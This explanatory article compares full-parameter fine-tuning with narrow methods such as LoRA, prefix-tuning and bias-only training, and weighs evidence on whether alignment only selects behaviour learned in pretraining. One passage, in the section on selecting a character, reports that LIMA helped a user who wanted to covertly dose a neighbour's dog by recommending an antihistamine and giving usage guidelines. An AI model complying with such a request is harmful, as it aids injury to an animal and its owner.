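# Full-parameter fine-tuning and narrower methods for alignment and for adding knowledge

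## Fine-tuning methods and the question they raise

Fine-tuning continues the training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. Developers of large language models use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to teach a model new facts, or to improve its grasp of a field or language. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model computes. A narrow adaptation method leaves most or all of the original weights unchanged. It trains a small share of them, trains new weights added to the model, or adjusts only the input. Narrow methods need far fewer computing resources. According to a common rule of thumb, they are good enough for changing behaviour, but adding knowledge requires full-parameter fine-tuning.

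### From pretraining to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it predicts the next token at every position in a huge quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else, but only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because its training text contained both patterns.

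Post-training follows pretraining and has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but only in the desired answers to example prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

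Most of this work is alignment training, which aims to make a model follow instructions and behave helpfully, honestly and safely. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) similarly defines alignment as post-training that steers a pretrained model toward behaviour people prefer. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) lists one common way to train for safety at each stage: supervised training on malicious requests paired with safe replies, preference training on harmful and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning with a reward for safety.

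Knowledge injection aims to make a model recall and use facts it did not know. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) describes typical cases, such as events after the model's training data ends and details internal to a firm. Adapting a model to a domain or language is broader, since it adds vocabulary and ways of reasoning as well as facts. Developers often do this by continued pretraining, meaning more next-token prediction on raw text from that domain or language. Continued pretraining uses far more data than instruction training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which studied programming and mathematics, used about 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining and about 100,000 prompt-and-response pairs for instruction training.

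There is no sharp boundary between these purposes. Zhao and colleagues give a series of examples that moves gradually from style to fact: writing in British English, writing as a British person would, playing an athlete competing for England, and behaving as though England had won the 2025 World Cup. A model that consistently does the last has, for practical purposes, learned a false fact, and it is hard to say at which step style became knowledge.

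### Full-parameter fine-tuning

Suppose the base model has weights $\Phi_0$ and the training set consists of prompts $x$ with desired answers $y$. Full-parameter fine-tuning starts from $\Phi_0$ and looks for the weights that solve

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

as Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write it. In words: for each token of each desired answer, raise the probability that the model assigns to it, given the prompt and the answer so far. The change from $\Phi_0$ has as many free entries as the model has weights.

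Full-parameter training needs more memory than running a model, which requires little more than the weights. Training also requires a gradient for every trained weight (how steeply the error rises or falls as that weight changes) and the optimizer's records. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Thinking Machines notes that training software often stores these at 32-bit precision, while the weights need only 16 bits. For a model of 8 billion weights, the two averages take up 64 GB and the weights another 16 GB, which fills an 80 GB card before any gradients are stored. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit with a model of that size and trained it on eight such cards. Thinking Machines estimates that full training generally takes about ten times as many processors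 as running the same model.

Full-parameter fine-tuning also takes a lot of storage, because each fine-tuned version is a complete new model. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 TB.

### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA is based on a hypothesis by Hu and colleagues that the change a task requires in a weight matrix has low rank, that is, few independent directions. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction and can add to a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ any matrix of the same size. Hu and colleagues drew on earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that pretrained models still learn well when training can move their weights only within a small random subspace.

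Any matrix of rank $r$ or less is the product of a $d \times r$ matrix $B$ and an $r \times k$ matrix $A$. So one can train those two thin matrices in place of the full change:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training leaves $W$ frozen and updates only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. For an input $x$, the layer produces $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update, and dividing by $r$ keeps that strength roughly the same across ranks. Multiplying by $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, and $B$ uses each number to scale one direction in the output space. At rank 16, however long training lasts, the adapter's effect depends on only 16 numbers computed from the layer's input, and it can change the output only along combinations of 16 directions.

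Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model. Setting both matrices to zero would also do this, but training could then never change either one, because each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full matrix $W'$, the chain rule gives $\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^{\top}$ as the gradient for $B$ and $\frac{\alpha}{r}B^{\top}G$ as the gradient for $A$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero at first and the first step changes only $B$. Thinking Machines notes that changes in $A$ have little effect until $B$ has grown, so the effective learning rate (how far the model moves at each step) rises during the run.

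A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 adapter, $B$ and $A$ have 131,072 entries in total, or 0.78% of that number. At rank 128, the share is 6.25%. Dennis and colleagues point out that the saving in trainable weights disappears as the rank approaches half the matrix's smaller dimension, 2,048 here. At full rank, with adapters on every matrix, LoRA can express roughly whatever full training can. The low-rank hypothesis therefore matters only at small ranks, where LoRA trains far fewer weights than full training does.

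Since frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank-4 updates to two of the attention matrices in each layer, the file saved for each fine-tuned version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. After training, the developer can permanently add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

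The saving in computation is smaller. Thinking Machines counts the multiplications for an $N \times N$ matrix $W$ and a single input. Full training uses $N^2$ for the forward pass, $N^2$ for the gradient with respect to the layer's input and $N^2$ for the gradient of $W$, a total of $3N^2$. LoRA freezes $W$ and so skips the last step, but it performs all three for both $A$ and $B$, at $3NR$ per matrix, where $R$ is the rank. Its total is $2N^2 + 6NR$. With $N = 4096$ and $R = 16$, full training takes 50.3 million multiplications and LoRA takes 33.9 million, about a third fewer. Above a rank of $N/6$, or about 683 for this matrix, LoRA would need more multiplications than full training.

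He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, contradict this, holding that LoRA adds operations in training as well as in unmerged use. The count above is easy to check and supports Thinking Machines' claim, provided the software skips the gradient of $W$. The number of operations alone doesn't determine speed on real hardware. He and colleagues find LoRA's overhead most noticeable on a single processor, and they attribute its speed in distributed training to lighter traffic between machines. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per processor with LoRA on GPT-3 and 32.5 with full training, but they had split the model across several processors, so either fewer operations or less communication could explain the difference.

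### Other narrow methods

One family of methods trains a subset of the existing weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The survey *EfficientLLM* (2025) calls these methods selective, and *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Foundation Models* (2025) lists versions that train the last quarter of the layers, 3% to 10% of the weights, or as little as 0.5%. The selected weights can change in any way, and because they can be scattered across a matrix, even a sparse change can have high rank.

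Bias-only training is an extreme form of selection. Biases are constants that a layer adds after its multiplication, and they make up under 0.1% of the weights in the same list. Training them shifts a layer's output by the same amount for every input, so it cannot change how the layer weighs one part of its input against another. Even so, *BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) found bias-only training competitive with full fine-tuning on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, with small to medium amounts of training data.

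Prompt tuning freezes the model's weights and trains a few vectors that are placed before the input as if they were words. Prefix-tuning adds such vectors at every layer, which makes it more expressive than prompt tuning. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranks both methods as more expressive than prompts made of ordinary words. Both are limited in how they can change attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones in certain proportions. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved that a prefix can draw some of a layer's attention to itself and bias the layer's output, but cannot change the relative proportions of attention among the input tokens. They concluded that prefixes can call up or combine skills from pretraining but cannot teach a task that requires new attention patterns.

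Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that explanation for deep models, in which they observed prefixes changing attention patterns considerably. The two findings are compatible, because a bias in one layer's output changes what the next layer has to attend to. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the limits of prefixes to a trade-off in which lengthening either the prefix or the input weakens the other's influence. Under both explanations, prefixes have some limit. In a toy experiment in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), trained vectors improved a network that had learned to predict tosses of coins with random biases, but could not make it an optimal predictor for a mixture of just two coins. Training the weights allows more because it can change how the network updates its internal state.

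Other methods edit the model's internal activity directly. *ReFT* (2024) defines methods in which a small trained function overwrites the model's internal representation at chosen layers and token positions. Later layers receive the edited version but perform the same computation on it as before.

Prompting involves no training. Instructions, worked examples and missing facts can go into the input, but the model retains none of them once the text is gone. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no model with fixed weights can solve every possible task through a single prompt of reasonable length. Very short prompts rarely enable a model to do long tasks it would otherwise fail, and with very long prompts the model tends to give the same answer to every query that has the same length and last token. These theorems cover arbitrary tasks,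 so prompting can still work well on tasks close to what the model already does.

### The common rule

The rule of thumb is to use a narrow method for behaviour and full training for knowledge. For example, *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) compares LoRA with full supervised fine-tuning on an 8-billion-weight model meant to play fictional characters. With LoRA, the model easily learned the format of the dialogues, such as the markers for actions, but learned little about the characters' world and relationships. A higher learning rate helped it learn more but also caused overfitting (memorising the examples too closely to generalise), and the KuaiRP team chose full training.

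Other versions of the rule make different claims. Stack Overflow's *a brief summary of language model finetuning* (2024) holds that most knowledge comes from pretraining, that continued pretraining can add more, and that small, high-quality datasets suffice for alignment. This version concerns the amount of data and the kind of training, not how many weights change. Zhao and colleagues report, and dispute, the belief that fine-tuning of any sort works well for tone and format but poorly for facts. Evidence for one of these versions need not support the others. The version about weights is also uncertain, since *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found that LoRA matched full continued pretraining on a 1-billion-weight model once its rank was high enough.

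The version about weights also combines three claims, each of which could be false on its own. One is that alignment adds little, because the base model already contains the wanted behaviour and training only has to select it. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the best-known form of this claim, and Ben-Zaken and colleagues similarly interpret their results from training only the bias terms as a sign that fine-tuning mainly exposes what pretraining taught. If the claim is false, a small update might still be enough for alignment, provided that what alignment adds is compact.

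Another claim is that a small update can't store much, which the KuaiRP team attributes to LoRA's low rank. But a capacity limit only restricts how much information an adapter can hold. By itself, it doesn't explain why a small adapter would fail to hold a handful of facts, or why it would succeed in holding a behaviour that takes a lot of information to specify.

The remaining claim is that small updates disturb little of what the model already knew, which is the second half of Frankle and colleagues' title. However, the number of trained weights does not determine the size of their effect. A change to one bias affects every input that passes through the layer, and a large $\alpha$ or a high learning rate can make even a rank-1 update large.

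## The view that alignment selects behaviour already learned

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis and provided its best-known test. The paper proposed that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, so alignment only has to teach it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, alignment training makes the model usually follow a question with a helpful reply, but the content of that reply draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

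Supporters of this view point to how little alignment requires. A thousand examples are enough to produce a good assistant, so the examples can't have supplied much of its knowledge. A tuned model mostly produces the same words as its base model, and the words that differ are mostly polite or structural. With a well-written prompt, a base model behaves much like a tuned one, even though its weights haven't changed. If all of this holds, alignment training adds nothing new of substance, and there is little reason to change billions of weights for it.

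### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The team wrote another 200 and took the remaining 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied questions but answers in a uniform voice, so they filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

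They then gave 300 new prompts to the resulting model, also called LIMA, and to several other models. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, picking the better one or declaring a tie. LIMA's answer won or tied against GPT-4 in 43% of cases, against Anthropic's Claude in 46%, against Google's Bard in 58% and against OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. The team graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked.

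To find out what made the small dataset work, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point. Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions also produced a higher score than training on wikiHow, where every question is a "how to", although the two sites differ in other ways. Enlarging the training set as much as sixteenfold made no visible difference to the score.

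The dialogue experiment in LIMA is perhaps the best evidence for selection. The 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. The team then added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model conversation from nothing.

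This argument is partly right. The fine-tuning text was too short to contain many facts, and LIMA could do things its examples didn't cover, such as writing a stand-up routine about an electricity company in the style of the comedian George Carlin. Its knowledge of Carlin almost certainly came from pretraining.

But "enough" means enough to satisfy these judges on these prompts, and GPT-4 still won 57% of its comparisons with LIMA outright. GPT-4's base model and post-training both differed from LIMA's, so the study can't show which accounts for the gap. The flat curve is also narrow evidence because it comes from one small model, one website and one grader of general helpfulness. Critics of the hypothesis have since measured how scores on benchmarks with checkable answers change with more data. LIMA's training was ordinary fine-tuning with no adapter, so it tested how much data alignment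 needs, not how many weights have to change.

### Judges who reward style

Preference ratings are a poor guide to what a model knows. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

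Results were very different on tests with right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions one might look up on Wikipedia, training to imitate ChatGPT lowered the 13-billion-weight base model's score from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-weight model's from 17 to 10. ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained copy 81%. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time when given the same prompt a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for that copy. In one example, the copy explained a point about reinforcement learning with the same kind of overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but the explanation was entirely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'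 ratings.

This weakens LIMA's main result, which depends on ratings by crowd workers and a cross-check by GPT-4. LIMA's answers may have been as good as their ratings suggest, but judges of this kind could not have determined whether they were.

Surprisingly, Gudibande and colleagues agree with the hypothesis, even though they were reporting a failure. They found that training a weaker model on a lot of ChatGPT's text did not give it ChatGPT's knowledge, while scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. They concluded that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to bring out what the model already knows. Their results support the claim that modest, broad fine-tuning adds little knowledge, but not the claim that a small amount of tuning brings a model to the level of the best assistants.

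They also trained on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, and the 13-billion-weight model's score rose from 20 to 27. Neither this rise nor the fall to 15 cleanly measures what the model knew, because the benchmark counts only exact matches with the reference answer. A model's score can rise because it learns to answer in three words, or fall because it learns to chat, without any change in the facts it knows. Gudibande and colleagues themselves attribute the falls to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

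### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had an aligned model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

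They ran this on 1,000 prompts with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, and its chat version. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and that token was in the base model's top three at 92.2%. They also compared three pairs of base and tuned models and found that 5% to 7% of positions shifted, slightly below the 7.8% implied by the top-three figure. The shifted tokens were words such as "However", "Here", "Thank", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry", which are used to structure an answer, make it polite or refuse a request. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the animal's size were at unshifted positions. The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on, and after about five tokens the chat model's choice ranked better than fifth on average in the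 base model's predictions.

The method favours the base model, because the base model is always given the aligned model's text up to that point. Given an answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can continue fluently. Without that opening, it might have followed the question with another question. The test therefore measures whether the base model predicts the same next token as the aligned model, which is much easier than producing the whole answer.

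A small share of shifted tokens can also matter a great deal. The chat model's answers averaged 247 words, so if 7.8% of tokens are shifted, an average answer contains at least 19 that the base model would have been unlikely to choose. Each one changes the context for the tokens after it. Even one can reverse an answer, as when the chat model writes "cannot" where the base model would have written "can".

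A low count of changed tokens also does not, by itself, distinguish a change in style from a change in knowledge. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model behaves as though England had won the 2025 World Cup. It might differ from its base model only in the few tokens that name the winner, and the analysis would count it as almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues' argument therefore depends on which tokens shifted rather than how many. On everyday questions those tokens were mostly stylistic, but that is weaker evidence about mathematical proofs, where one changed token in the middle can decide whether the result is right.

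### Alignment by prompting alone

If alignment only selects a manner of answering, a prompt should be able to select it too. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt and named the method URIAL. The prompt contains general instructions and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. It is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every query. One sample question is about how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a refusal that comforts the user and suggests better options.

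They scored the results on 1,000 prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, each on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 gave all the scores except those for safety, which came from ChatGPT. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL, three examples | Tuned version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
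| Mistral, 7 billion weights | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On the two stronger base models, the prompt beat the developers' fine-tuning. On the smaller Llama 2, the prompt raised the safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a longer version with eight examples raised the score to 4.97.

This is the strongest part of the argument for the hypothesis. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so everything in the answer came from either pretraining or the prompt's 1,011 tokens. A base model can therefore act as a passable assistant without fine-tuning.

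It is harder to say how passable the answers are, because the scores have the same weakness as LIMA's. When Lin and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 unstyled examples, its answers averaged 87 words and scored 3.56 for factuality. With URIAL, they averaged 200 words and scored 4.16. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so either the polished prompt produced more accurate answers or GPT-4 scored polished answers more highly. Lin and colleagues found 87.8% agreement between GPT-4's judgments and people's, but Gudibande and colleagues' experience is a reason not to rely on that too heavily.

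A prompt can score about as well as fine-tuning without changing the same things, so its success doesn't show that training does only what the prompt does. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the prompted Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its name to Meta, while Mistral's tuned version denied that the name had changed. Tuning had made that answer less accurate, so it had affected more than style. Lin and colleagues still expect models to need fine-tuning for programming, mathematics and work as interactive agents.

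### Small and large updates on the same instructions

Unlike the experiments described so far, those in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compare a narrow method with full-parameter fine-tuning, mostly on Llama 2. The researchers trained each model once with a rank-8 LoRA adapter and once in full, on instruction sets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, and then repeated Lin and colleagues' token analysis.

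The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far each tuned model had moved from its base model. It is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ. After LoRA training, the divergence was high in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply. The adapter had mainly learned how to begin responses and sentences, and the rest came from what the base model had already learned. More training data hardly changed this. After full fine-tuning, the divergence was larger and spread more evenly through the sentence. The shifted tokens were words such as "However" and "typically" after LoRA training, but words of every kind after full fine-tuning. In the fully tuned model's answers, about 81% of the words that began with a shifted token also appeared in its fine-tuning data.

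Ghosh and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge. They judged free-form answers, partly through GPT-4's factuality scores from 1 to 5, rather than using a standard knowledge benchmark, because they considered multiple-choice tests unreliable. After training on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 3.42 with LoRA and 2.07 with full fine-tuning. The gap was smaller on Tulu, a mixture of 326,000 examples, where LoRA scored 3.72 and full fine-tuning 3.35. LoRA training on only 1,000 of the Tulu examples scored 3.48, higher than full fine-tuning on all of them.

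For the rest of the evidence, four experts with doctorates marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers and searched the training data for their source. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to a training example about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. One model, asked about the largest and shortest words in English, had apparently mixed in material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts inferred these links from reading both texts and from some reworded questions, which is weaker evidence than retraining the model without the suspect example would be.

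These results show that full fine-tuning made the models produce more false statements, but not that the models had lost the facts. A model can still encode the right answer while reproducing a phrase from its training data, and a different prompt might recover that answer. Ghosh and colleagues' scores also fit poorly with a steady loss of facts, since the fully trained model's factuality rose from 2.13 after 1,000 Tulu examples to 3.35 after 326,000. With the same increase in data, LoRA made modest gains, from 3.48 to 3.72 in factuality and from 3.46 to 3.85 in helpfulness.

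Another problem with the comparison is that Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both methods. Zhou and colleagues started LIMA's full fine-tuning at a fifth of that rate and lowered it from there. The fully fine-tuned models may have done badly because the training steps were too large, and a lower rate could have changed their weights less. So the experiment can't show whether the number of trainable weights or how far they moved caused the poor results.

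A finding by Ghosh and colleagues also counts against a neat split between style and content. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama 2 on LIMA's training answers, which are long and thorough. The model learned to write similar answers even on subjects it knew little about, and it filled them out with made-up claims. When they had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and trained again, their human evaluators found far fewer false statements. Changing the length of the training answers, which is clearly a matter of format, therefore changed how much of what the model wrote was true.

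### Selecting a character

A broader form of the view holds that alignment selects a character. Pretraining text comes from countless kinds of writer, and to predict it well a model must be able to continue in the voice of any of them. The helpful assistant is one such voice, or a blend of several. One can write the idea as a mixture:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the continuation and $c$ ranges over the characters who might be writing. In the pure selection view, alignment training changes only $P(c \mid x)$, the probability that a given character is writing. It doesn't change $P(y \mid x, c)$, the probability that this character would write $y$, which was learned in pretraining. Training that added skill or knowledge would have to change $P(y \mid x, c)$.

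The formula gives a rough reason why a few examples might be enough. Suppose the base model assigns the assistant a probability of one in a million. Text that is about a million times more likely if the assistant wrote it than if another candidate did would raise that probability to about one half. That is about twenty bits of evidence, which a few sentences could supply. The number is only an illustration, because gradient training does not perform this calculation.

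Character also explains some results better than format does. LIMA's training set had only 13 examples in which the assistant partly or fully refused a harmful request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies of ChatGPT produced less toxic text as training went on, because they had learned its tendency to decline. The researchers describe this kind of copying as imitating a "persona", and they concluded that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another group's persona.

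However, the thirteen examples made safe behaviour more likely but did not select it reliably. LIMA responded safely to only 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent, and it did worst where the intent was implicit. It refused to reveal a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something untraceable into a neighbour's dog's food, it recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

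If this account is right, "superficial" is a misleading word for alignment. Two characters with the same underlying knowledge can have different values, refuse different requests and admit ignorance at different points, and these differences matter to users. A small update might be enough to change the character, which would favour narrow methods, but it might also be enough to make the character worse.

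On this view, alignment can only select characters whose abilities the base model already has. The experiments here, from 2023 and 2024, barely test that limit. They cover supervised fine-tuning, prompting and, in Llama 2's chat version, reinforcement learning from human preferences. None used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model can earn reward for solutions that no example demonstrated.

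## The view that post-training adds skill and knowledge

Most of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from people or GPT-4 choosing the answer they prefer. Tests with right and wrong answers support it less. Scores in mathematics keep rising long after a model has learned the format, and retraining only the output layer recovers just part of what alignment changes. Critics conclude that post-training teaches skills and helps a model take in new facts. If they are right, alignment has to store something new in the weights, and a small update might not have enough capacity for it.

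### Scores that rise with more examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on training sets of increasing size. The tasks were school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark, up to 7,500 examples), programming (up to 10,000), following detailed instructions (up to 15,000) and questions that require two facts in sequence (2,700).

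On each task, accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in mathematics, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiplied the score by about 1.35. The fitted curve gives 48% at 1,000 examples, close to the model's actual score of 46.5%. In programming, $b$ was 23.43, so ten times as many examples raised the score by only about a tenth. Both curves still rise with more data, whereas LIMA's was flat. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would put the mathematics score above 100% after about 280,000 examples. Each curve is also based on only a handful of dataset sizes.

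Raghavendra and colleagues also trained the same Llama 3 model on LIMA's own 1,000 examples. That version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, less than a third as many as the version trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to those problems, it chose the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. GPT-4o apparently favoured chatty wrong answers over terse correct ones. On the two-fact questions, however, it favoured the more accurate model.

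To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers from four versions of the model, trained on 0, 100, 1,000 and all of the examples. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. The hypothesis is therefore right that a model needs very little data to learn style. The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes in mathematics tracked reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98) more closely than format errors (0.93), but with only four versions, that difference is too small to mean much.

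A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that slow growth in scores doesn't show that the skill was absent before training. The test measured how often a model got a problem right, not whether it ever could. A base model that finds the right approach one time in ten will score about 10%, and training that only makes it use that approach more often will raise its score steadily.

### Using facts from after pretraining

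The same researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the training cutoff of their Llama 3 model, and wrote two questions about each. The first was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The second required a further step, such as who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

They started with the base model and a version they had already trained to reason through two-step questions about older facts. They either fine-tuned each model on the direct questions, with the event and answer as the response, or put the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to direct and two-step questions.

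| Model | No new facts | Fine-tuned on the facts | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 / 12 | 65 / 37 | 49 / 34 |
| Trained to reason | 32 / 27 | 81 / 55 | 86 / 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model both to learn new facts and to use them. The results support this for facts given in the prompt, which raised the two-step score by 44 points for the reasoning model and 22 for the base model. Fine-tuning on the facts raised it by almost the same amount for both, 28 and 25 points, so most of the reasoning model's lead after fine-tuning existed before it saw any new facts. The direct scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence because the models had trained on those questions.

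Even so, fine-tuning tripled the base model's score on questions about events that happened after its pretraining data ended, so the strict claim that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining is false. Zhou and colleagues claimed only that nearly all of it does, and a hundred facts learned in fine-tuning don't contradict that. Raghavendra and colleagues updated every weight in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a narrow method would have done as well.

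### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial, which they define as whatever a new output layer alone can recover. A language model's earlier layers turn all the text so far into a vector $h$, the final internal representation. The output layer, a single matrix $W$, multiplies $h$ to give a score for every possible next token. A new $W$ can change which token the model picks for a given $h$, but not how the earlier layers compute $h$.

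The procedure starts with a base model and its aligned version, which both read the same question and the same partial answer. The aligned model produces probabilities $P_a$ for the next token. The base model, with all its earlier layers frozen, produces $P_b = \mathrm{softmax}((W_b + \Delta W)h_b)$. Training then adjusts only $\Delta W$, to bring the two sets of probabilities as close as possible over all positions $t$:

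$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(P_a^t \,\|\, P_b^t\right)$$

This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. Chen and colleagues chose it because ordinary fine-tuning on outside answers might teach the base model things that alignment had not. They used about 3,100 questions from four benchmarks and tested on other questions from the same benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives percentages for the base model, the base model with a retrained output layer, and the aligned model.

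| Model | GSM8K: correct | AdvBench: most harmful rating | TruthfulQA: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 3.7 / 14.0 / 23.0 | 66 / 0 / 0 | 34 / 66 / 68 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 6.6 / 22.6 / 32.4 | 80 / 0 / 0 | 23 / 55 / 71 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 22.4 / 27.7 / 44.0 | 92 / 12 / 6 | 33 / 64 / 75 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 63.8 / 67.0 / 72.3 | 29 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 65 / 74 |

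On Toxigen, the fourth benchmark, the new output layer reduced the toxicity score to zero for all four models, as full alignment did.

For safety and toxicity, a new output layer was almost enough. The layer's only input is the base model's $h$, so $h$ must already have contained the information needed to pick a refusal. This favours the selection view, at least for openly harmful questions. The safety test had only 100 such questions, all of a kind the layer had trained on, so it doesn't show how the layer would handle cleverly disguised requests.

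In mathematics, the new layer recovered 53% and 62% of the gain from alignment for the two Llama models, 38% for Qwen and 25% for Mistral. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it recovered between 67% and 94%. In one mathematics example, the smaller Llama 2 with its new output layer worked out the total cost of some pastries step by step, as the aligned model did, but made an arithmetic error, adding \$204, \$160 and \$330 to get \$894 instead of \$694. The layer matched the aligned model almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens of an answer and less well after that.

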